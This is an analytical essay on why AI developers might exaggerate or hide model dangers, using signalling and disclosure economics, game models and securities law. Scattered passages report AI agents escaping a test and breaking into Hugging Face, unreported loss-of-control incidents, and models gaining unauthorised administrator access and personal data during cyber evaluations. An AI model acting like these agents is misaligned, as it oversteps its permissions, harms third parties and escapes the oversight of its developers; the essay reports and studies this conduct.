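A costly signal is an action that would cost too much if the claim were false. Suppose a developer can make its announcement only if it also restricts the model to selected users and gives up the other sales. If this puts off most false claimants, so that they announce only 5% of the time, the result is:

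(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 ÷ 0.22 = 82%

An expensive action helps an investor judge a developer's claim only if developers whose claims are false would lose more by taking it. Restricted release might meet this condition, because a developer with a truly dangerous model would risk lawsuits and a ruined reputation by selling it to everyone, and so loses less by holding it back.

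Suppose that any developer gains $200 million if people believe its model is dangerous, that restricting a model costs $500 million in lost sales, and that selling a dangerous model to everyone would cause the company $400 million in expected damage. A developer with a dangerous model gains $100 million by announcing the danger and restricting the model (200 + 400 − 500). A developer with a harmless model would lose $300 million by doing the same (200 − 500), so it stays quiet. But if restriction costs only $150 million in lost sales, the developer with the harmless model would gain $50 million (200 − 150), which gives it a reason to claim falsely that its model is dangerous.

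### What a restricted release really costs

The strength of the signal Anthropic sent by restricting the release of Mythos Preview therefore depends on how much revenue the company gave up. No public estimate of that loss appears to exist. It could have been large, since programmers and security teams would presumably have paid to use the model. Competitors also had time to catch up, and some did within weeks.

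Restricting access to Mythos would have lost Anthropic fewer sales if it had too few chips to serve every customer. In the draft that leaked in March, Anthropic had described the model as expensive to run. A company short of chips has to ration a model somehow, and safety sounds like a better reason than lack of capacity. This is an inference, because Anthropic has not said how many customers it could have served in April.

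The early users were also the customers a software company would most want. Partners such as Amazon and JPMorganChase could buy much more from Anthropic later, and their participation brought prestige that ordinary advertising can't provide. Anthropic's usage credits of up to $100 million were partly a gift to defenders and partly a free trial of the kind companies often offer large customers. At October's rate of sales, $100 million was less than half a day's revenue, though Anthropic's sales were presumably lower in April.

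Restricting the model was probably a smaller sacrifice than it looked, so the 5% figure is too favourable to the claim. If developers making false claims were willing to restrict their models 20% of the time, belief in the claim would rise only to 53% after the announcement.

Large partners also make a false claim risky, because companies such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft employ people who can tell within days whether a model finds real flaws. A developer that had invented its results would be giving these experts the chance to discover it. The partners might keep a disappointment to themselves because they had lent their names to the project, but a single disgruntled engineer could leak it. The choice of partners may therefore have been better evidence that the claim was honest than the lost revenue was.

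### The security case for early access

A restricted release can also make sense for reasons unrelated to signalling. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release decision as a game between a developer, a defender who repairs software, and an attacker who breaks into it. The developer moves first and can give the defender the new model for a chosen period before the attacker gets it, release it to both at once, or withhold it from both.

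The defender and the attacker then race. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can wait for the repair and study it to learn where the flaw was. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability κ that depends on the model, so the step takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps gives each side's average time to finish.

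With the probabilities that the study uses for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a single flaw takes the following times, leaving out the attacker's option of studying a repair:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both have Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

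Giving the better model to both sides makes them both faster, but it lengthens the attacker's average lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. The repair usually comes first only when the defender alone has the better model. The study's central result is that defenders are protected by having a better model than the attackers.

The developer in the game maximises the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview, when the attacker and defender race over two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. It reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 with an immediate public release. Because the probabilities are uncertain, Landolt and colleagues then varied them at random. A head start of some length was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the model, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview. They also cite Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and used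 early access to Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

The 168-day figure is unreliable. Five simulated security experts, all GPT-5.1 models from OpenAI with different instructions, produced the probabilities by converting test scores into weekly success rates. The researchers had no public data on which to base the cost of delay, so they picked a value from the range in which a limited head start was the best choice. The game also has only one developer. In reality, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos Preview on a British network test within about a month, and an attacker who can use a competitor's model is no longer a generation behind.

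Even so, the basic argument for a head start doesn't depend on these numbers, only on a long repair process and a model that helps attackers substantially. A developer with no interest in publicity could have chosen something like Project Glasswing, so the restriction doesn't prove a marketing plan. The study doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives were good either, because Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer cares about defenders, and they leave prestige and early customers out of its calculations.

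### Do warnings raise share prices?

Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November 2026, when it listed at an offer price of $83. On 30 November, as rumours about its encryption research peaked, its shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Tufekci's argument that developers profit from panics relies heavily on this episode.

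The rise had many possible causes. Amodei published an essay the same day, in which he called for laws to slow the most advanced AI and disclosed the six-week training delay. International Business Times' *Anthropic shares jump 15% after CEO calls for limits on advanced AI* (2026) presents the rise as happening despite the essay, whereas the Korean report suggests the commitment to safety may have increased investors' trust. Investors were also buying back in after the share fell to the $70s, well below its offer price, the week before. It had already risen 11.0% on the previous Friday in a broad rally, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). And 金融界 reports market talk that Anthropic's recurring revenue in November had beaten expectations, which would be a good reason to buy regardless of any panic.

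An event study can't separate these causes, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, too few to establish how they normally behave. The timing of the rise helps only slightly. By 9:47 in New York, 17 minutes after the market opened, the shares were already up 8.9%, more than half of the day's gain. Investors made that early move on news from the weekend or early that morning, which included the encryption rumours and possibly the talk about revenue.

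The papers on lattices came out that evening and did not threaten any encryption in use. If excitement about a broken internet had lifted the shares, they would probably have fallen afterwards. Instead they reached a record of $123.18 during trading on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). But by then the NSA had announced that AI companies had made other discoveries, which could have renewed the excitement, so the record does not show whether excitement had lifted the shares in the first place.

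Security vendors that had made no such discovery gained too. Palo Alto Networks rose 10.1% on 30 November, and on 3 December it and CrowdStrike each rose 14%, according to Parekh. Anthropic's profit from the panic is therefore not evidence that the company caused it.

By contrast, an earlier warning led to a fall in AI shares around the world. On 12 September Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown, citing among other dangers the risk that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and the shares fell on Monday 14 September. The table combines closing figures from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) and *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低* (刘, 2026) with the Korean report's figures for November.

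| | 14 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | +0.7% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | +1.4% |
| Micron (memory chips) | −5.3% | +6.7% |
| SoftBank (a major investor in OpenAI) | −10.7% | n/a |
| Anthropic | not listed | +15.9% |

Shares in SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, were down 5.3% during the day and those in its Japanese competitor Kioxia were down 6%, according to AP's *Asian are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (2026). Dan Baker of the research firm Morningstar told AP that SoftBank's shares probably fell because regulators might slow AI development.

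SoftBank had another problem that day because Altman had said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which delayed a large payout for its early investors. Oil prices were rising after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that traders saw an 88% chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday. These pressures would have hurt many shares, but more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, which suggests that something specific to AI also contributed to the losses.

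Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, and explains that investors were separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. A slowdown would hurt chip sellers and save their customers money.

The September fall doesn't show how the warning affected the companies whose chiefs gave it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were still private. The closest thing to a direct measure is the 2% fall in shares of SpaceX, which is run by Musk and gets part of its business from AI. SoftBank's loss also suggests that a call to slow down can be expensive for a developer's backers, though it is unknown how much of that loss came from the delayed share sale.

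Amodei delivered a similar message on both dates, but chip shares fell the first time and rose the second. Perhaps by November investors thought that strict rules were unlikely or that the six-week delay was trivial. Two days with opposite results can't establish that warnings raise a developer's value. Anthropic's shareholders did well during the encryption panic, but the evidence that the panic made them richer is weak.

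### The case for the developers

Many of the people who give these warnings appear to believe them. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that "this is not a marketing stunt", and that executives who phrase things sensibly for the press express fear in private. He was leaving his job, which is a greater sacrifice than writing an essay about risk while keeping it. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Even Seymour, who regards such talk as a sales pitch, accepts that both men speak in good faith.

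Erkan's Field Diary's *For AI leaders Doom is a form of hype!* (2026), a post by a media scholar, accepts that AI leaders are sincere but rightly points out that this doesn't settle how their statements affect markets, regulators and the public. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to take jobs at AI companies, and may read an ambiguous test result as confirmation, so a sincere company can exaggerate without knowing it. Someone who fears extinction within a decade can still be wrong about a model's present hacking skills.

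Warnings also create legal risks. A company that has publicly called its model dangerous will struggle to persuade a court that it couldn't have foreseen the damage, and if it exaggerates after listing its shares, it may also break securities law. Governments that believe the warnings may act on them. Officials had their own reasons for June's export controls and the NSA's reported halt to the developers' cryptography research, but a company that wanted only to sell software would hesitate to encourage such measures.

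Overstating danger can also make the public hostile to developers. Solnit describes deep distrust of everyone in the industry, especially its leaders, after Coxon's post. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) treats recent reports of AI's destructive power as grounds for fear and aggressive regulation, a response that a marketing department is unlikely to want. Parekh connects the panics to a voter backlash against data centres and expects the new Congress to be more willing to slow the industry down. A developer can ask for rules that suit it, but it can't control which rules frightened voters demand. The largest developers might still prefer hostility to obscurity, especially if their customers are companies rather than the general public.

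The developers' best defence is that some of their alarming claims were accurate. Independent testers confirmed most of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws. Altman's remark could still be right, because a true claim can also be good marketing, but that is no reason to dismiss the claim.

### Why profit doesn't show that a warning is false

AI developers profit from fear of AI, but the dangers they describe can still be real, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm companies profit from fear of it. The developers' profit should still affect how much weight their announcements carry.

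The investor again starts with a 20% belief that a developer has a dangerous model. If warnings earn nothing, developers with such a model might announce it 60% of the time, while those without one might make the same claim 10% of the time, by honest mistake. An announcement then raises the investor's belief to 60% (0.12 ÷ 0.20). If warnings become profitable, both groups announce more often, and the rates might rise to 90% and 30%, as in the first example. An announcement then raises the investor's belief to only 43%. Profit makes the announcement weaker evidence that the claim is true, but the investor still has more reason to believe it than before the announcement.

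If the profit motive led every developer to claim that its model was dangerous regardless of the facts, the investor would learn nothing from the announcement and would still put the chance of danger at 20%. Concluding that the danger is unreal would require a reason beyond the profit motive. People who dismiss warnings can also have interests at stake, as Altman and CrowdStrike's chief executive did.

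An announcement could lower the investor's belief below 20% only if developers with harmless models were more likely to announce danger than developers with dangerous ones. That would require many developers with dangerous models to keep quiet about them.

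## Why a developer might hide or understate danger

Developers with dangerous models have reasons to keep quiet about them, and silence may help them. According to a well-known result in economics, silence shouldn't help a company because outsiders will assume the worst about it, but this holds only under conditions that AI developers rarely meet.

### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a result about voluntary disclosure, in which a company can publish or withhold verifiable private information but can't falsify it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the argument using students who decide whether to reveal their grades. The same argument applies to developers deciding whether to disclose a model's dangers.

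Suppose every model has a danger score from 0 (harmless) to 100, all scores are equally common, and each developer knows its own score and wants to look safe. If nobody publishes their score, outsiders assume the average of 50. Developers with lower scores will publish to correct that impression. The silent developers now average 75, so those with scores between 50 and 75 publish too, which raises the average of the rest to 87.5. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until outsiders assume that any developer still silent has the highest possible score.

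Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure has drawbacks, such as the expense of verifying a result or the harm from telling competitors something useful. If publishing hurts a developer as much as 10 extra points of danger would, a developer with a score of 80 does equally well by publishing or staying silent. Publishing leaves it as badly off as a score of 90 would, and if it stays silent, outsiders assume it has the average score of developers above 80, which is also 90. The most dangerous fifth of developers therefore say nothing. If publishing hurt as much as 25 extra points would, half of them would stay silent.

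Another obstacle, which Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985, is that outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to report. Suppose 25 of 100 developers have run no tests and can't prove it. The 25 most dangerous of the other 75 can then hide among them by staying silent. The untested models have an average danger score of 50 and the hidden ones about 83, so outsiders give every silent developer a score of about 67. A tested developer with a higher score than that gains by staying silent. Silent developers are still more dangerous on average, but half of them have no test results to hide.

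AI companies in China publish so few safety results that outsiders there face Dye's problem in an extreme form. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could find published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by launch. The companies may have tested others privately. The count also includes models from as early as 2021, when few could have done much harm, so 3.6% is a poor measure of how many dangerous models went unreported.

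### Tests that a developer doesn't run

In Dye's theory, companies get information by chance, but AI developers choose which tests to run and can profit from skipping one. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that a free test would reveal a serious danger. A clean result would be worth $20 million in customers' trust, and a bad one would cost $300 million in safeguards and lost sales. Running the test would then lose the developer $44 million on average (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 300).

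Running the test pays only if missing a real danger would cost the developer more than $220 million (44 ÷ 0.2), for instance through lawsuits after an accident. If most of the damage would fall on other people, the developer may prefer not to know, and it can then truthfully say it has no evidence of danger.

A test can also miss a dangerous ability because it includes too few attempts. If a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, while 30 attempts will all fail only 4% of the time. A company that reports no successes in five attempts is telling the truth and may believe that its model is harmless. Outsiders can spot the weakness if the company publishes the number of attempts, but they can't tell from that number whether the company wanted a weak test or just had little time.

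### What a dangerous finding can cost

Most of the harm to an AI developer from disclosing a danger comes from how other people react, but some comes from the developer's own rules. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber danger. According to Goryachev's personal blog, the company paused internal work on Astra that fell short of a stricter security standard, moved the model into isolated testing environments and expanded its monitoring. Each of these steps takes up staff and computing power that OpenAI could have used on products.

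A finding can also delay a launch. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 was meant to give the US government time to assess the model, and that the public launch followed on 9 July. Anthropic fared worse in June, when export controls forced it to suspend two models. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had announced an extension of Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, ten days before the controls. A company with such plans has a lot to lose if its own description of a model leads a government to restrict exports.

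Lawyers can also use a developer's disclosures against it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company on 4 August that they intended "to take decisive action to protect our citizens". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the company misled the public about its precautions. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have warned less, although California's main grievance is that the company didn't take enough care.

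Hiding a danger carries risks too. Staff may leak the results, and a court may order a company to hand them over after an accident. Smith notes that managers in ordinary companies disclose bad news more often than disclosure theory can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for disclosing it late. AI companies sometimes disclose bad news as well. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covers an August 2026 risk report in which Anthropic described new concerns about its models' behaviour and revealed an unreleased model.

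### A warning that competitors also hear

Competitors can also take a warning as a sign that a developer is ahead. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) examines what happens if developers know this. In his model, a developer has verifiable evidence of a hazard and can publish a warning or say nothing. It knows whether its research is advanced, but its rival doesn't. A warning leads defenders to act, for example by patching software. The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its next research investment. A confirmed hazard makes hurrying riskier, but the rival also has more to gain from catching up with an advanced developer.

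The model uses these symbols:

- q is the share of developers with evidence of a hazard that are advanced.
- u is how likely the rival must think it is that the developer is advanced before speeding up becomes worthwhile.
- K_H and K_L are the losses that an advanced developer and a less advanced one suffer if the rival speeds up. K_H is larger because an advanced developer has a lead to lose.
- b is the developer's benefit from reporting, which includes a lower risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry and any outside reward.
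- C is the highest possible cost of preparing a report. Each developer's actual cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C.

If q is no larger than u, warnings never make the rival speed up. If q is larger, the rival speeds up after a share b ÷ b† of warnings (or after all of them once b reaches b†), where:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u)

With q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_H = 3, K_L = 1 and C = 10, the threshold b† is 3 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 0.1), or 7. At b = 2.1 the rival therefore speeds up after 30% of warnings. A developer reports a hazard only if its cost is less than b minus its expected loss from the rival's reaction. This gives the share of hazards that each type of developer reports:

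- Advanced: (2.1 − 3 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 12%
- Less advanced: (2.1 − 1 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 18%

If the rival never reacted, both would report 21%. Given the same evidence of danger, a developer that would lose 1.5 by reporting it publishes the report if its research is less advanced and withholds it if its research is advanced.

Only the 30% figure keeps both sides' behaviour consistent. If the rival ignored every warning, both types would report equally often, 60% of warnings would come from advanced developers, and ignoring them would be a mistake. If the rival always sped up, advanced developers would never warn, so it would be responding only to companies that weren't ahead. At 30%, exactly half of the warnings come from advanced developers, and the rival has no reason to prefer speeding up or ignoring them.

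Doubling b to 4.2 doubles the reporting rates and the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning. With twice as many warnings, each twice as likely to make the rival speed up, the overall chance that it does so is four times as large. Half of the warnings still come from advanced developers, so someone who checked only who was issuing them would miss the change.

Ding proves that if a developer's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it as well, voluntary warnings make an accident less likely. Warning puts the developer at a disadvantage, so it wouldn't warn otherwise. An outside reward, such as a subsidy or publicity, removes this guarantee. In Ding's illustration, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival's acceleration raises it by 4. Applied to the example here, with the whole increase in b coming from an outside reward,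 those figures mean that raising b from 2.1 to 4.2 doubles the number of warnings but shrinks the average reduction in risk from 0.26 to 0.17 points per hazard found.

### How confidential reporting changes the result

A developer might instead report to defenders through a confidential channel that its rival can't see. Such a report would probably reach fewer defenders, so its benefit here is 1.8 instead of 2.1. An advanced developer will accept this 0.3 reduction whenever it expects to lose more than that from a public warning. The rival's reaction therefore has to fall until the expected loss is also 0.3. Since the developer loses 3 when the rival speeds up, the rival must do so after only 10% of public warnings (0.3 ÷ 3).

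| | b = 2.1 | b = 4.2 | b = 2.1, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported by advanced developers | 12% | 24% | 18% |
| Hazards reported by less advanced developers | 18% | 36% | 20% |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| All hazards after which the rival speeds up | 4.3% | 17.3% | 1.6% |

Both types of developer report more hazards when they have the confidential channel, including developers that still report publicly, because the rival reacts to fewer warnings. But this benefit depends on secrecy, and partial leaks like those that fed the encryption rumour could still prompt a rival to speed up.

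### Do real rivals behave this way?

Ding assumes that the rival would keep to its schedule if it heard nothing. But leading AI developers may already be working as fast as their staff and chips allow, in which case a warning couldn't speed them up. He also assumes that the lead is small enough for the rival to catch up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and developers with such a lead would have more reason to issue warnings than to withhold them.

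The model has only one rival, which learns about the developer's progress only through the warning. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview included test scores, so competitors didn't have to infer that Anthropic was ahead. In the model, the warning proves the hazard beyond doubt, which few real announcements do on the first day. The model also leaves out developers that avoid looking for evidence of danger, because its developer receives that evidence without looking for it.

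There is little real evidence for the effect. OpenAI expanded its programme for giving selected security experts access to its models a week after the Mythos announcement, but the programme had been running since February, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic changed OpenAI's plans. In his better example, OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows a developer reacting quickly to news of a rival's progress, though not to a safety warning.

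Ding tests some of his assumptions and finds that advanced developers still withhold more when reporting costs follow other plausible patterns. When speeding up costs some rivals more than others, a larger reward still produces more warnings and more acceleration, but the share of warnings from advanced developers rises slightly instead of staying fixed. Fear of competitors plausibly keeps some warnings private, but the percentages are only illustrative because nobody has measured b or K_H for a real company.

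### Late and missing reports

None of the following cases includes proof that a company knew of a danger and deliberately hid it. Several are delays or disagreements about what the company had to publish.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its term for a short safety report, until about three weeks later. Google said that the first version was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. But the public could use the model during those weeks, so calling it experimental did little to reduce the need for a report. In April OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, so the disagreement in that case was about which models need a report.

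xAI released Grok 4 that July, also without a safety report. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card in August. For about six weeks outsiders had only his word that there were any results.

A company can also publish little without breaking a promise if it has promised little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Those industries set a demanding standard for such a young field, but the scores still show that outsiders often can't accuse a company of omitting a result, because it never promised one.

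OpenAI's case in 2026 is different because the company had made a specific promise. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during the year.

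OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed both models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. According to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. That omission is awkward for OpenAI because its agents had recently escaped from a test. But OpenAI left out the tiers in all four categories, including cyber offence, where it had publicly given Astra its most alarming rating under the older policy. That looks more like a failure to apply a new reporting format than a plan to hide one result.

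### How many incidents went unreported

Two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). The most serious allegation is in California's complaint, which says the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of its agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

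If those figures are right, the public record includes only about a third of the incidents. It could still give a fair idea of how bad the worst ones were, if those were the ones OpenAI chose to publish. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. OpenAI itself gave the state the figure of 80, but California accuses the company of stonewalling by refusing to give details of all the incidents and handing over redacted documents and blog posts.

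It is unclear how many of the unpublished incidents OpenAI had a duty to report. According to Fortune (2026), California generally requires developers to report a loss of control to regulators only when it causes injury or damage. Some incidents may have been harmless, but outsiders can't check that without a description of each one.

OpenAI said that the July incident had not affected customer data, and that it was introducing more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily have thought that nobody's data was involved. Two days after California sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which includes a section on how the company responds to and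 discloses incidents.

Weak monitoring explains part of the case better than concealment does. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that its agents had escaped only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. If so, OpenAI couldn't have disclosed the escape sooner, although California argues that the company missed or ignored earlier signs.

### Disputes over whether a model crossed a threshold

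OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 led to a dispute about what its cybersecurity rating required. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman announced it as the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. In the model's system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but treated it as "High" because it couldn't rule this out. Altman therefore claimed more than the tests supported.

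OpenAI's policy had promised extra safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the policy's wording ambiguous and said that the system card had clarified it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

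The two sides also disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that it did not, but admitted having no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help.

OpenAI assumed the model posed a high cyber risk because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed the model fell short of the autonomy threshold even though it couldn't measure autonomy definitively. The tests may justify the difference, and people can honestly disagree about indirect evidence. Still, OpenAI published its narrower reading of the rule with the model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. The reading would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published it months earlier.

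### How a company can exaggerate and hide at once

A developer decides separately what to say about each finding, so one that exaggerates one danger may still hide others. Skill at hacking can help sell a model to programmers, but a tendency to escape from tests or deceive its operators makes a model harder to sell and may require the developer to add safeguards. A developer that cared only about profit would publicise the hacking skill and say as little as possible about the escapes and deception.

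The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex fits this pattern. Altman advertised the model's cyber rating, and within days OpenAI argued that the model lacked the autonomy that would have brought further duties. But OpenAI had also added its strongest cyber safeguards to date, so the ability it advertised brought duties too.

A company can look impressive even when it loses control of its AI. California complains that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" about the Hugging Face attack evoked science fiction about rogue AI, when the cause was careless testing. If California is right, OpenAI could have exaggerated how extraordinary its agents were while understating how badly it had supervised them.

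## Rules that make claims easier to check

Developers may keep quiet to avoid being punished for exaggeration, or warn about everything to avoid being punished for silence, so a good rule has to discourage both. It also has to work fast, because investors and officials react to a claim within days, while a court case can take years.

### What securities law forbids

American companies may not mislead investors about anything material. Under a Supreme Court test from 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under a 1988 decision, judges assessing an event that may never happen weigh both its probability and its size, so even an unlikely disaster can be material. A 1% chance of an accident that would halve a developer's value is an expected loss of 0.5% of that value, or about $7 billion for Anthropic at its closing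 price on 30 November.

US securities law mostly allows companies to stay silent. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission breaks the main securities anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that publishes only its good test results therefore takes a legal risk that it would avoid by publishing nothing.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, has brought several cases over false AI claims. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in penalties for advertising uses of AI that they couldn't back up. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, whose drive-through ordering system had needed human help with most orders. That April it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he raised more than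 $42 million by claiming that AI made purchases that contract workers actually made by hand. In each case investigators could compare the claim with the company's own records. None of the cases involved a company overstating how dangerous its product was, which would be much harder to prove.

Like Nate, Anthropic had to obey the anti-fraud rule as a private company, but it took on stricter duties when it listed in November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors can now sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Their losses are measured from the offering price of $83, even if they paid more on the first day. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed that day at just over $97. If a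 false statement sent the shares 30% below the offering price, investors could claim up to about $24 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could trace to other news.

Listing also brought Anthropic under Regulation FD, which stops a company from giving material news to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential. A private briefing to a shareholder such as Amazon about an unreleased model probably needs more care now than it did in April.

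The prospectus is still a developer's own account rather than an independent check, though lying in it now carries far heavier penalties. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

### How a warning protects the company that gives it

Anthropic spent 93 of the 335 pages of its October filing on risk factors, the things that could hurt an investment. SpaceX had spent 38 of more than 250 pages on them, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*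 (Nolan, 2026).

These warnings inform investors, but they also make the company harder to sue. *Risk Factors*, a guide for companies going public by the law firm Cooley, lists reducing liability as one purpose of such warnings. *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, by the law firm Katten, explains that under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, investors can't sue over a prediction that came with a sufficiently specific warning. If a Claude model caused a disaster next year, shareholders would have difficulty claiming that Anthropic had hidden the possibility. A hospital that the model had shut down could still sue, because its case wouldn't depend on what Anthropic had told investors.

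Congress has given listed companies a stronger version of this protection. It excludes statements made in an initial share offering, but it can cover statements Anthropic makes later. Both versions protect only predictions. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of AI agents was one, but a statement that an existing model can exploit software flaws describes the present, so cautious language does not excuse it if it is false.

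Katten describes three ways in which a warning can fail to protect a company. The warning may be so general that any company could have written it, leave out the size of a known problem, or present something that has already happened as a possibility. The exercise company Peloton had warned that it might end up with too much inventory, and an appeals court let investors sue because they plausibly alleged that it already had too much.

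This last rule may explain the part of Anthropic's risk section that is most useful to outsiders, which describes what its models did rather than what AI could do. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information.

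The general warnings are weak evidence because leaving out a risk can cost a developer billions, while including an unlikely one costs almost nothing. Suppose 99% of developers with a dangerous model would warn of catastrophe in their prospectus, and 90% of those without one would do the same. An investor who thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous should raise that estimate to only about 22% after reading the warning.

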